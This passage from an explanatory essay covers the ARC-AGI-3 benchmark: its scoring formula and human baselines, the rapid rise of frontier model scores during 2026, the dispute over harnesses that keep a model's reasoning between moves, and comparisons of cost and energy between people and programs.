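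A program that takes 17 actions or fewer reaches the cap of 1.15. The paper's text gives the highest score for a level as 115%, although the printed formula would give 132%. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which can't exceed 100%. In a five-level game, a program that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count, which would be 17 in this example. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation changed it because one lucky early choice could decide a level. The foundation estimated that this change and a higher cap together had an effect of about half a percentage point.

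ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two people finished each game. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One game was finished by everyone who tried it, but another was finished by only 2 of 14 people. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

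*momom2's Shortform* calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would give the result they wanted. The criticism was reasonable when programs scored below 1% and ARC Prize presented people as scoring 100%. But the measure makes programs look worse by comparing them only with people who succeeded, so if a program does well on it, its lead over an average person is larger than the score suggests.

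### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined replays to find out why these two models from that spring did no better. The models often identified an action's effect correctly but failed to work out the general rule behind it. They also mistook new games for ones from their training.

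The models were only partly responsible for the early failures. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and contact with the game. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check that program against what has happened so far, and plan with it, which is close to what Tsividis's agent did. With Anthropic's Claude models, the harness scored about 99% on the public games. It used a stronger model to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better score, so the result does not reflect first attempts alone.

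Scores on the private games then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

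The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from an account of ARC Prize's December results by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Astra described each game as a set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of the board and plan its moves, without a harness designed to make it do so.

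More thinking also reduced the number of actions Astra needed. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost $26,098, compared with $48,090 at medium effort, because Astra finished games in fewer moves. Experience and computation can partly replace each other here, as training and search did in Jones's Hex programs.

### The harness dispute

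The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model with different memory. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories.

In July, OpenAI had complained about the earlier test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model wrote about a sixth as much text and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That score was still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average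 person.

ARC Prize uses a plain harness because people can build their own knowledge of the games into a more elaborate one. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University used its designers' strategy, which suited one game but was useless in another. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the first game but left it at 0% on the second.

Chollet told OpenAI that a harness built for the test should not count, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, and asked for the settings and cost to be stated clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

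Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. Memory clearly matters a great deal, but the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and reached only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the rise from 38.3% to 99.9% must have come from the newer model.

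The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, because those tested in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A test that erased their thoughts after every key press would be a poor measure of how fast they learn. The standard harness is more useful for comparing different companies' models.

A more serious doubt is that nobody outside the companies knows how much relevant practice a model has had. ARC Prize suspects that companies' models had seen many examples of its earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used the correct colour code for them without being told. Developers could also train a model on thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, although this is harder because the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. Many of the people tested had presumably played video games too.

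### What a game costs a person and a program

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid each person at least $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 a game. By this measure, Astra cost about 27 times as much as a person.

However, people finished fewer games. At their 42% success rate on the public games, each finished game cost about 35 dollars, including the five-dollar bonus for success. Astra cost roughly ten times as much per finished game, though the gap would probably be smaller on the harder private games.

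The difference in energy is much larger. A brain running at 20 watts for ten minutes uses 12,000 joules, which ARC Prize values at 0.067 cents. Nobody has published how much energy Astra used. If electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour made up a tenth of its price, each game took about 600 million joules, or about 50,000 times as much as the brain. Even if electricity made up only 1% of the price, Astra used thousands of times as much energy as the brain.

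Smaller systems already come much closer to human energy use. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry in ARC Prize's competition that ran a compressed open model on one graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Such a card draws up to 600 watts, so the run used at most about 19 million joules. If the run covered 55 games, it used around 350,000 joules per game, or 30 times as much as a person.

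The tests differ because Frieder designed the system for these games, while the people had never heard of them. Still, the result suggests that Astra's costs are a poor guide to the energy a program must use, just as Deep Blue's were in chess. For now, people use far less energy than the programs when learning a new game, although they have lost that advantage in chess.

### Typical players and the fewest possible actions

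Astra beat typical first-time players, who may be far from the best possible play. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two stricter standards for the public games. One combines the best first attempt by any player at each level. The other is an estimate of the fewest actions a player who already knows all the rules would need to complete a level.

Suppose the baseline for a level is 24 actions, the best first-time player took 15, and someone who knew the rules would need 12. A program would get the maximum score whether it took 20 actions or 13, so even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how close a program is to the minimum. ARC Prize saw some human testers beat the baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level, so the typical person clearly had room to improve too.

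The best possible learner can't count on finishing in 12 actions, because it has to use some of them to find out what the keys do. It may not match the 15 either, since the best of ten people may have been lucky. No one has calculated the true minimum for these games, which would require deciding which rules a player should consider possible before the game starts and how likely each one is.

The results don't quite refute Chollet either. His ratio divides by prior knowledge as well as new experience, and Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. It might need fewer actions than a person and still convert experience into skill less efficiently. But people also start with knowledge from evolution and from years of handling real objects, which raises the accounting problem from the first section. ARC Prize tried to avoid this problem by making games that need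 only basic ideas most people share. The median person was not at the limit on those games, counting only the actions each player took.
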